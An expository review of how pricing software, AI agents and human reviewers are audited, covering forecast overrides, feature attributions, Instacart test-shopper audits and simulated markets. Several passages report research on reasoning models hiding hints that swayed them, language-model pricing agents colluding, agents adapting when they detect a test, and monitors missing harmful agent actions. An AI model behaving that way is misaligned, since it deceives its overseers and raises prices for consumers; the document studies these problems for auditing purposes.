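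In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) reported that letting merchants at a spare parts chain change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so a large number of new products is unlikely to explain the improvement.

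One plausible explanation is that a merchant who corrects a forecast adds a fact, such as a garage chain's plan to change suppliers, and leaves the algorithm to calculate the order. A merchant who overrides the order has to do that calculation as well. But the two experiments also differed in their software and dates, so comparing them does not properly test this explanation.

Correcting inputs makes the person's contribution harder to see. If a planner at the coffee retailer raises the demand forecast and the software calculates the order from it, the ordering log shows no override, so the software appears to have acted alone even though the planner changed the order.

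*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2024) describes a large American airline where separate departments for network planning, pricing and revenue management each supply inputs to a common pricing rule. Using the airline's own data and internal models, the researchers showed that its prices made little sense as the choices of one rational decision-maker but could be explained by these separate inputs. An earlier version reports that the airline persistently used biased forecasts, that teams didn't allow properly for one another's biases, and that correcting one team's biases alone would have had little effect on the market.

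That last finding complicates attribution, which usually involves changing one input and observing the effect. Suppose the coffee retailer's planners enter a demand forecast that is too high, and its pricing team separately sets a minimum price of 10.40. Correcting only the forecast leaves the price at 10.40 because of the minimum, and removing only the minimum leaves it there because of the forecast. Correcting both lowers it to 10.00. An auditor who tested the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so she also needs to test combinations when several people provide inputs to one system.

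### Copying a price or leaving it alone

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) uses data on millions of price recommendations that a software company made to nine hotels, along with the prices the hotels' managers set and the resulting bookings. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to enter a different price they had to open other screens and type it in.

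When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. The share rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10% of the current price, though one would hope for a lower share if large changes deserve more thought. But the managers changed the price of a given room and date only about once a month, while the software updated its recommendation about four times as often. They adopted only around a fifth of all the updates. A supplier or a critic could report either 84% or 20% as the acceptance rate for the same hotels.

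When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by an average of 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which the manager and the software's designer both act strategically. Changing a price takes up the manager's time but requires nothing of the software, so the designer exaggerates recommendations to get her to act, and she discounts what she sees. They estimate an exaggeration factor of 1.2, which means that the software recommends a rise of 12 when its own information supports 10. They inferred the exaggeration from the pattern of prices, and nobody observed it directly. If they are right, a manager who trims a recommendation may be correcting an exaggeration rather than resisting good advice, and an auditor shouldn't assume that a logged recommendation was the system's best estimate.

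In the same model, the managers' pricing reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by 1% to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often. These simulations suggest that the managers' main failing was changing prices too rarely, though a hotel that automated its pricing might see different results. The researchers also estimate that managers had access to potentially very precise information of their own, but rarely found it worth the effort to use.

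### Supervising agents

People who supervise an agent can approve each step, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. The second approach leaves fewer approvals in the log but doesn't necessarily mean less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes as users of Claude Code gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.

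Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring by people who have learned when to step in. That may be true of many users, but an agent that doesn't ask for approval also gives its user more occasions to interrupt. People who keep using a product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. Neither rate shows whether experienced users would notice a dangerous action, because the study did not plant any to test them.

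In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that much of supervision consists of telling the agent something it didn't know.

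Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its business customers had built. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, though an overseer would probably want it to be higher for complex tasks. Claude also made these classifications, using whatever context it could see, and some customers may have had people check the work later. "In the loop" is also a low standard, since it would include all the testers who approved a dangerous command.

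Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, so an automated check now makes most of the decisions that users previously made. The August test gives some idea of how much protection users' approvals had provided. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

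### What the reviewer knows and the software doesn't

There is strong reason to treat human review as a formality when one person approves a long list of outputs without adding any information. The testers who approved dangerous commands did this, and the hotel managers came close, because they had information of their own but rarely used it. The evidence for human review is better when people act on information the software lacks, which probably explains the results for growing products and the corrected forecasts for spare parts. To benefit from that knowledge, a company should give people a few decisions to make and an easy way to enter what they know.

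Reviewers can also catch absurd prices, but so can a rule that blocks any price outside a set range, and reviewers can tire after 50 requests. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that pricing algorithms took to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01 and cost small vendors up to £100,000. Either an attentive reviewer or a price limit would have stopped both errors. The retailer needs Maria for the prices that look normal but are wrong for a reason only she knows, such as the rival across the road closing on Friday.

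The retailer can find out how often that happens by asking people to give a reason for each change, then calculating the value added for each kind of reason. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited adjustments. Recorded reasons would help the retailer decide which ones to limit. Suppose its planners make 400 adjustments in a quarter. In 100 of them, the planner cites a specific event, and the error falls by an average of 6 points. In the other 300, the planner only feels that the figure looks low, and the error rises by an average of 3 points. Across all 400, the adjustments make forecasts worse by an average of 0.75 points. A director who saw only that average might ban all adjustments, including those based on specific events, which made forecasts more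 accurate on average.

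## Feature attributions and written reasoning as evidence

The retailer can ask its planners to explain their changes, and it can also get explanations from its software. A feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs, or "features", a number for how much it moved the output. A language model can also write out its reasoning, usually before it answers, in text called a chain of thought. The price recommender produces no written reasoning, so an auditor who wants to know why it proposed 10.40 for the coffee has to use attributions.

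### Dividing 0.40 between two inputs

Suppose the recommender proposed a price of 10.40 based on the demand forecast and loyalty-card data. It pools the loyalty-card data across customers so that they all pay the same price. With ordinary values for both inputs, it would have proposed 10.00. An analyst can run it with each combination of actual and ordinary values.

| Inputs set to this week's values | Recommended price | Rise above 10.00 |
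|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.00 | 0 |
| Loyalty data only | 10.10 | 0.10 |
| Forecast only | 10.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 10.40 | 0.40 |

The two inputs add a total of 0.30 separately but 0.40 together, perhaps because the recommender recommends a higher price when strong demand comes from loyal customers. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a rule for dividing the extra 0.10 between them. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when added.

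| Order | Loyalty data adds | Forecast adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty data, then forecast | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Forecast, then loyalty data | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.15** | **0.25** |

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

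*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Shapley values to explain single predictions, in a framework called SHAP. It shows that only one way of dividing the credit among a model's inputs has a certain set of desirable properties. One of these properties is that the shares add up to the whole difference between the prediction and a baseline, so shares of 0.15 and 0.25 would explain a difference of 0.40. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations of inputs, so the software usually tries a sample of them.

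An input's Shapley share can differ from how much the price would change if the retailer switched that input off. Removing only this week's forecast would lower the recommended price by 0.30, from 10.40 to 10.10, although the forecast's share is 0.25. Removing only the loyalty data would lower the price by 0.20. These two reductions add up to 0.50, which is more than the total price difference that the shares divide among the inputs.

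### Why was it 10.40 and not what?

The shares explain the recommendation, not the sale or the profit. If the manager would have charged 10.40 without the recommendation, the recommender had no influence on the price, but the shares are still 0.15 and 0.25. The retailer could divide the 224 of extra profit the same way, with 83.50 for the loyalty data and 140.50 for the forecast. But it would have to know how many jars it would have sold at 10.10 and 10.20, and that the manager would have approved those prices. Explanation software can't supply either fact, because it only runs the recommender on different inputs.

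The shares also depend on the baseline. The calculation above compares this week with an ordinary week. Suppose last week's forecast was just as high as this week's and only the loyalty data has changed. Compared with last week, the price has risen from 10.20 to 10.40, so the loyalty data gets the whole 0.20 and the forecast gets nothing. Both calculations are correct, but a director who hears that "the forecast had no effect on the coffee price" needs to know which baseline was used.

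Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. To work out what the loyalty data does alone, the software must replace the forecast. It can use an ordinary forecast, as in the example, or the forecasts that usually go with this week's loyalty data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that these two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. Suppose the forecast and the loyalty data always rise and fall together. Under the second approach, each input alone implies the full rise of 0.40, so each gets a share of 0.20. The loyalty data would get 0.20 even if the recommender ignored it. The first approach avoids this, but it tests the recommender on combinations that never occur, such as keen loyal customers and a weak forecast, where its output may be strange.

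Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attributions from causal effects, since most attribution methods measure associations relative to a baseline the analyst chose. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The retailer should at least record its baseline and how it treats missing inputs, and choose both before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several combinations and publish the one that gives personal data the smallest share of the attribution.

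### When standard methods disagree

Analysts often use more than one explanation method, and the results can conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-one had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

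The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which has 20 inputs. But two of them, LIME and a version of SHAP, agreed closely on which regions of an image mattered. When the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, 86% of the answers either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or showed that the person didn't know.

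SHAP and LIME can be expected to disagree somewhat because they measure different things. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the inputs, while LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near the case being explained. The choice of method can change what a customer is told. In the credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs across 100 cases, but LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The system passed only the top four inputs to the language model that wrote the explanations. Home ownership would therefore appear in an explanation based on LIME's overall ranking but not in one based on SHAP's, and a company legally required to explain a refusal could defend either explanation.

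Even a single method can give different answers. LIME and the sampling version of SHAP use random samples, so rerunning them on an unchanged input gives slightly different numbers, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. An auditor can measure this noise by running the method several times before she interprets a small difference. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that, even with the method fixed, models that make the same predictions can receive different attributions. If the retailer's supplier replaced the recommender with one that proposed identical prices, the official reason for the coffee price could therefore change.

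*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) warns that agreement between two attributions doesn't establish that either is faithful to the model. For example, both methods might have tested the recommender on the same unrealistic combinations of inputs.

### Does a model mention what swayed it?

Written reasoning is easier to follow than a list of feature attributions. But a model generates this reasoning in the same way as its other output, and nothing guarantees that it matches what determined the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it does match. They usually test this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

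*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an influential 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influenced their answers. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given this answer before, and an answer key obtained through unauthorised access. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this design and reuses it. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer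 than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account shouldn't reassure an overseer that the model has disclosed what influenced it.

These percentages depend heavily on the test, so they should not be quoted as fixed properties of a model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in reasoning. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, or 94.8% under a second way of classifying the same answers. He attributes the gap between 74.8% and the earlier 39% to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

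Comparisons within one study are more informative. Young tested 12 models that anyone can download and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size hardly affected the rate. Models acknowledged hints about unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own earlier answer only 35.5%. This may be a problem for a company whose agent can see its previous decisions about a customer.

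Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords. By this rough measure, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the retailer logs the customer-service agent's replies but discards its reasoning, it may lose the text more likely to reveal what influenced the agent.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without artificial planted hints. Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but business agents get much of their information from tools, such as a search of a customer's emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, compared these two sources in 15 models, including DeepSeek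 V4 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models for opinions on disputed questions and supplied information about the user's views. Among answers that followed those views, they counted how often the reasoning contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

A stated decision to follow the user's views appeared less often in all 15 models' reasoning when the information about those views came from a tool, even though its wording was identical. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Such statements were also less common when the models had to infer the user's views from raw material such as browsing history. The standard is strict, since reasoning that mentions the user's views without announcing a decision to follow them doesn't count. A second AI judge gave higher rates for every model, but the main findings held.

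Developers' disclosures suggest that written reasoning could become less useful as evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported that monitoring GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning works much less well than with earlier models, and that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic's audits continue to find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for comparison.

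The retailer may not be able to see the raw reasoning anyway. Developers have several reasons to withhold it, one being that competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments, but that might not include the retailer's internal auditor.

### Honest reasoning and high prices

A model can report its reasoning faithfully while doing something an overseer would want to stop. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine language models act as pricing managers in a simulated market. Two or three copies of the same model each ran a firm, and they set prices at the same time for 300 rounds. Before choosing a price, each copy saw its competitors' last prices and wrote out its reasoning. With two firms and a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price that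 maximised joint profit was about 1.92.

The collusion score is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 is full competition, 1 is perfect collusion, and a negative score means that the firms undercut each other below the competitive level. To measure faithfulness, Lee and Park listed the links that each agent claimed in its reasoning, such as that a competitor's price affected its own. They compared these with the links that statistical tests found in the agent's actual prices, sales and profits.

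| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Faithfulness, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Lee and Park found no significant relationship across nine models between how faithful a model's reasoning was and how much it colluded. GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning and still kept prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same faithfulness score, but one colluded nearly perfectly with two firms and the other fought a ruinous price war.

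Lee and Park also compared each agent's stated intentions with its pricing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched best, because it wrote that it would cooperate and then did. Their subtitle claim that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect collusion" is too strong for this model, since they accept that a regulator could identify the coordination from the reasoning alone. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that an auditor still has to check an agent's prices after confirming that its reasoning is faithful.

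The numbers are rough because each model had only six runs with three firms, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied greatly between runs. The faithfulness score covers four variables, and its formula gives about 0.17 even to an agent whose claimed links are all wrong. The statistical tests show that one series helps to predict another, not that one causes the other. The firms were also identical, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

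### Treating an explanation as a lead

An overseer can still use imperfect reasoning as a lead to investigate. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such reasoning is, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Some cases came from business, such as predicting whether an employee would soon leave. One model decided a case and explained its decision. Another model then predicted what the first would decide in a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without.

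The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, depending on the model. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, or 30%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models, even stronger models, that had made the same decision. This suggests models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong.

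Companies also use automated monitors to read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. In tests, these monitors have missed some harmful behaviour, but a monitor doesn't have to catch everything to be worth having. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring would probably have caught its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 if it had been running, though this is the company's judgment after the event.

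An auditor can test an explanation by changing the input it names and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose the customer-service agent refuses a refund and writes that the customer bought the coffee more than 30 days ago. The auditor disconnects the real payment tool, changes the purchase date to last week and resubmits the complaint. She has to repeat this many times, as with any rerun of an agent, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both the answers and the explanations can vary between runs.

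| Version of the complaint | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 40 |
| Purchase date changed to last week | 38 |
| Original date, but no record of three earlier refunds | 10 |

The date made little difference, although with 50 runs of each version the auditor can't rule out an effect of up to about 20 percentage points. The earlier refunds clearly mattered, but she found this only because she changed them too, even though the agent never mentioned them. An explanation can pass this test on every input it names and still omit the main reason for the decision.

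A true explanation can still fail the test. The purchase date and the earlier refunds might each be enough for a refusal, like the high forecast and the minimum price in the planners' example, so the auditor should also change them together. Her altered complaints should be plausible, because the agent may react to the date being impossible rather than recent.

Lee and Park suggest a similar test for pricing agents, with invented competitor prices. If an agent's reasoning describes it as matching every price cut, the auditor can enter a competitor's price of 9.80 for the coffee and check whether the agent lowers its own price to match. They caution that the test may fail if the agent detects it and adapts its reasoning, so the invented price should look like an ordinary one.

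## Outside audits with test shoppers, market data and simulated markets

An auditor can test an agent's explanation by changing a purchase date only if the company lets her run its software. Consumer groups, journalists and academics rarely get that access, and a regulator may want some evidence before it reveals which company it suspects. Without the company's help, all of them can still collect the prices the company shows its customers, study how prices move across a whole market, or let similar software compete in a simulated market.

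Test shoppers are useful when a company shows different prices to different people. They would not reveal that the recommender raised the price of the jar of coffee by 0.40, because every customer would see the same price of 10.40.

### Matched accounts at the same moment

Suppose the retailer also sells through an app, and a consumer group suspects that the app charges people more for coffee if they usually buy expensive brands. The group opens 100 pairs of accounts. It opens both accounts in a pair on the same day, with the same shop, type of phone and payment method. For a month, it uses one account to buy premium brands and the other to buy the cheapest. Then it looks up the same jar of coffee on both accounts in the same minute.

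In 60 pairs, the two accounts see the same price. In the other 40, the premium shopper sees the higher price 31 times and the lower price 9 times. If purchase history made no difference, each of those 40 results would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 1,500 audits. A split of 22 to 18 could easily happen by chance, though the group would still have learned that the app shows people different prices.

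If one account checks the price at 9:00 and the other at 9:05, a price change in between would look like discrimination. If the shop has one jar left and the first account puts it in a basket, the app may offer the second a substitute at another price, so the group should record whether the app lists the coffee as available. The group also needs some pairs of identical accounts. If prices differ within these pairs as often as between accounts with different purchase histories, purchase history probably isn't the reason.

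An audit can change the prices it is measuring. If 200 accounts request a ride from the same street corner, a ride-hailing app may treat them as a surge in demand and raise its fares. Auditors can reduce this effect by spreading their requests over many days and places.

Invented accounts may also generate too little data in a month of shopping for the software to treat them differently from one another. Real volunteers have years of data, but they differ in many ways at once.

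### Five baskets on Instacart

The best-known recent audit of this kind used volunteers to test Instacart's prices. Groundwork Collaborative, a think tank, ran the tests with Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and More Perfect Union, a journalism non-profit, and reported them in *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). In September 2025, 437 volunteers took part in tests of three Safeways and two Targets in Seattle, Saint Paul, Washington, D.C., and North Canton, Ohio.

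Most volunteers joined a video call, and one group sat together in a conference room in Washington. Everyone added the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. They mostly chose pick-up, so that delivery costs couldn't affect the prices. The researchers removed incomplete and incorrect submissions, which left 193 shoppers.

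About 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7% on average. Nearly all the shoppers at the Saint Paul Target fell into seven groups, and everyone within a group saw the same price for every product.

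An audit that recorded only final prices would have missed some differences. Everyone at another Washington Safeway could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some shoppers and as much as $5.59 for others, so the discount looked bigger to some of them.

Two screenshots from the same shop and the same minute are enough to show that the practice existed. They can't show how common it was, because the volunteers weren't representative of Americans and the test covered only five shops. In November, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar signs at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

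Groundwork Collaborative also estimated that these differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, or 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. A family would lose that much only if it were always in the most expensive group rather than always in the cheapest. In *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, Instacart rightly objects that the estimate treats short, random tests as if they gave a household the same result all year.

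*Same Cart Different Price*, a slide presentation by two of the investigators (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), overstates another result. It lists as a general finding that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price, but that figure comes from the Seattle test alone. In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart.

The lowest price also isn't necessarily what people would have paid without the tests. Instacart says it showed some customers slightly more than the pre-test price and others slightly less, while most saw the standard price. The volunteers couldn't check this because they never saw the pre-test price. They could measure the difference between two shoppers' prices, but couldn't tell whether the tests had raised one or lowered the other.

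### Random prices and personal prices

Instacart says the tests were short-term random experiments, not dynamic pricing or prices based on personal information. Auditors can distinguish these explanations by combining several kinds of comparison, but not from a single pair of screenshots.

| | Two identical accounts, same moment | One account, at different times | Accounts that differ in one trait, same moment |
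|---|---|---|---|
| Random price test | Often different | Usually the same while the test lasts | Often different, with no consistent pattern |
| Dynamic pricing, which follows supply and demand | The same | Often different | The same |
| Personalised pricing | The same | Usually the same | Different, mostly in one direction |

The difference matters legally because New York's pricing notice applies only when a price depends on personal data. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also proposed treating many undisclosed personalised prices as likely deceptive or unfair, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing*. A company therefore has good reason to describe its prices as random.

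The evidence from the volunteers mostly supports Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and past use of the platform, first one trait at a time and then together in regression models. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful. But the accounts weren't matched, and 193 people is a small sample. If basket totals have a standard deviation of 2.5%, which roughly fits the published prices, comparing two equal halves of the sample has an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference. A difference of that size is about $170 a year, based on Instacart's figure for a household's groceries. The study is decent evidence against a large surcharge on, say, richer shoppers, but it could easily have missed a small one. Safeway shoppers also weren't asked about their past use of Instacart, so the comparison by past use covers only Target shoppers.

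The price groups don't show how the software sorted people, either. It could have used income or a random number. If it assigned each account to a group at random once and kept it there, some shoppers would pay more every week even though nothing about them explained the higher price. Repeating the test with the same volunteers a month later would show whether the groups last.

Gardner and Gedye contrast Instacart's denial with its patents, which mention age, income, household size and purchase history. Instacart replied that the patents use overly broad language to keep its options open. Companies plausibly do write patents this way, and a patent doesn't show that anyone uses what it describes.

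Even a random price test can be part of how AI influences prices. In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, an AI pricing software company, and advertised that its tools could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3%. Such software uses random prices to find which products people will keep buying when they cost more. Retailers can then raise the prices of those products for everyone, and test shoppers will all see the same price again.

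The audit also revealed that Instacart itself had set the prices for Target's goods on its platform. Instacart first said that retailers set and control their prices there. Target then told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices from the web, added a charge to cover its costs and had been testing how large that charge should be.

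Instacart stopped all such tests on 22 December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company has since promised to show the same item prices to customers who shop at the same store at the same time, and never to use personal information to set those prices. Outsiders can check the first promise by repeating the September test. To check the second, they would need matched accounts, especially if prices vary again.

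Instacart still offers personalised coupons, which it regards as fundamentally different because they lower the price. For customers, though, the difference is partly in how the price is presented. If Anna gets a coupon worth 1.00 and Ben doesn't, Ben pays 1.00 more for the same coffee. Test shoppers should therefore record prices after coupons. They should also save a company's public web pages before contacting it, since Gardner and Gedye report that text about price testing in physical shops disappeared from Instacart's website shortly after they asked about it.

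### Petrol stations and Uber trips

Outsiders can sometimes study a price that is the same for every customer if they have data on many sellers from before and after some of them started using pricing software. Petrol stations suit this approach because they sell nearly the same product, change their prices often and display them publicly.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) estimated how pricing algorithms affected margins at petrol stations in Germany. They didn't know which stations had adopted the algorithms, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), where two firms competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

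Suppose a station changes its price four times a day for years and takes two hours to react to price changes at the station across the road. Then, one week in March, it starts changing its price twelve times a day and reacting within ten minutes. The station has probably installed pricing software, so the researcher marks March as the adoption date and compares its margins before and after with those of stations whose behaviour didn't change.

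A margin is the price minus the cost, so a small percentage change in price can produce a large percentage change in the margin. If a litre of fuel costs the station 1.52 including tax and sells for 1.60, the margin is 0.08. Raising the price to 1.61 costs drivers 0.6% more but increases the margin by 12.5%.

Some of the inferred adoptions will be wrong. Suppose that 80% of the stations marked as adopters really have the software, and that mistakes at neighbouring stations are unrelated. Then only 64% of the pairs marked "both adopted" really did. If margins rise by 10% when both stations adopt and don't rise otherwise, the average rise among the marked pairs is only 6.4%, so these mistakes make the software look less harmful than it is.

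Other mistakes could have the opposite effect. A new pricing manager might change prices more often and also charge more, without using an algorithm. Or one station might buy software, and the owner across the road might start changing his prices by hand twelve times a day to keep up. The researcher would conclude that both stations had adopted software, when one station's software had changed the behaviour of both.

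The pattern in the German results makes some of these explanations less likely. If better managers were responsible, margins should also rise at a station that adopted the software alone. A shared local cause, such as a third station closing nearby, could still produce the pattern. Stations with no rival in the area are a useful comparison. Software that merely forecasts demand better should raise their margins too, but software that works only by softening competition should not, because these stations have no local competitors.

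If the inference holds, this comes closer than test shopping to measuring influence, because it estimates what margins would have been without the software. But the estimate is an average, like the result of a holdout, so it can't show whether software raised a particular station's price.

Outside auditors can use trip data to study pay in a similar way. Inside Retail reports that research on 1.5 million Uber trips in the UK found that dynamic pricing was associated with lower real hourly earnings and greater inequality. The article adds that this doesn't prove Uber calculates the minimum each driver will accept.

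With so many trips, chance is unlikely to explain much of the association, but a large sample doesn't rule out other causes. If many new drivers join in the same months, each driver waits longer between passengers and earns less per hour, whatever the software does. The result also depends on how pay is measured. If pay per trip rises from 10.00 to 10.50 while trips per hour fall from 3.0 to 2.7, a driver earns 5% more per trip and 5.5% less per hour. Trip records also don't show what Uber might have offered another driver for the same journey. Personalised pay would be easier to detect if several drivers recorded the offers they received for similar trips at the same moment, as the Instacart volunteers did with prices.

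### Pricing programs in a simulated market

In a simulated market, researchers know what the competitive price is and can change one thing at a time. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) introduced the market that many later experiments reuse, which Lee describes. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and they set their prices at the same time, round after round. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

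q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. From this formula one can work out what each firm earns per customer in the market.

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92, the best price for the two together | 0.34 | 0.34 |
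| Firm 1 cuts its price to 1.66 and firm 2 stays at 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

If both firms charge 1.92, firm 1 can gain 0.07 by cutting its price for one round. But if firm 2 responds with the competitive price, firm 1 loses 0.12 in every round of the price war. A firm that cares enough about later rounds does better by keeping its price high. Economists call this tacit collusion because it requires no agreement between the firms.

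Calvano and colleagues gave the pricing to Q-learning programs. Such a program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation, for example after each combination of last round's prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates one entry in the table:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for next round)

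Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to future profits. Although nobody programmed the firms to cooperate, they settled on prices above the competitive level and learned to punish a price cut with low prices before returning to the high ones.

Lee notes that researchers disagree about what this means, since prices can also stay high because the programs haven't explored enough alternatives. Other programs often compete on price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested all 28 pairings of seven standard learning methods, including each method against itself, in a market where the products were identical and the cheapest firm won every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices.

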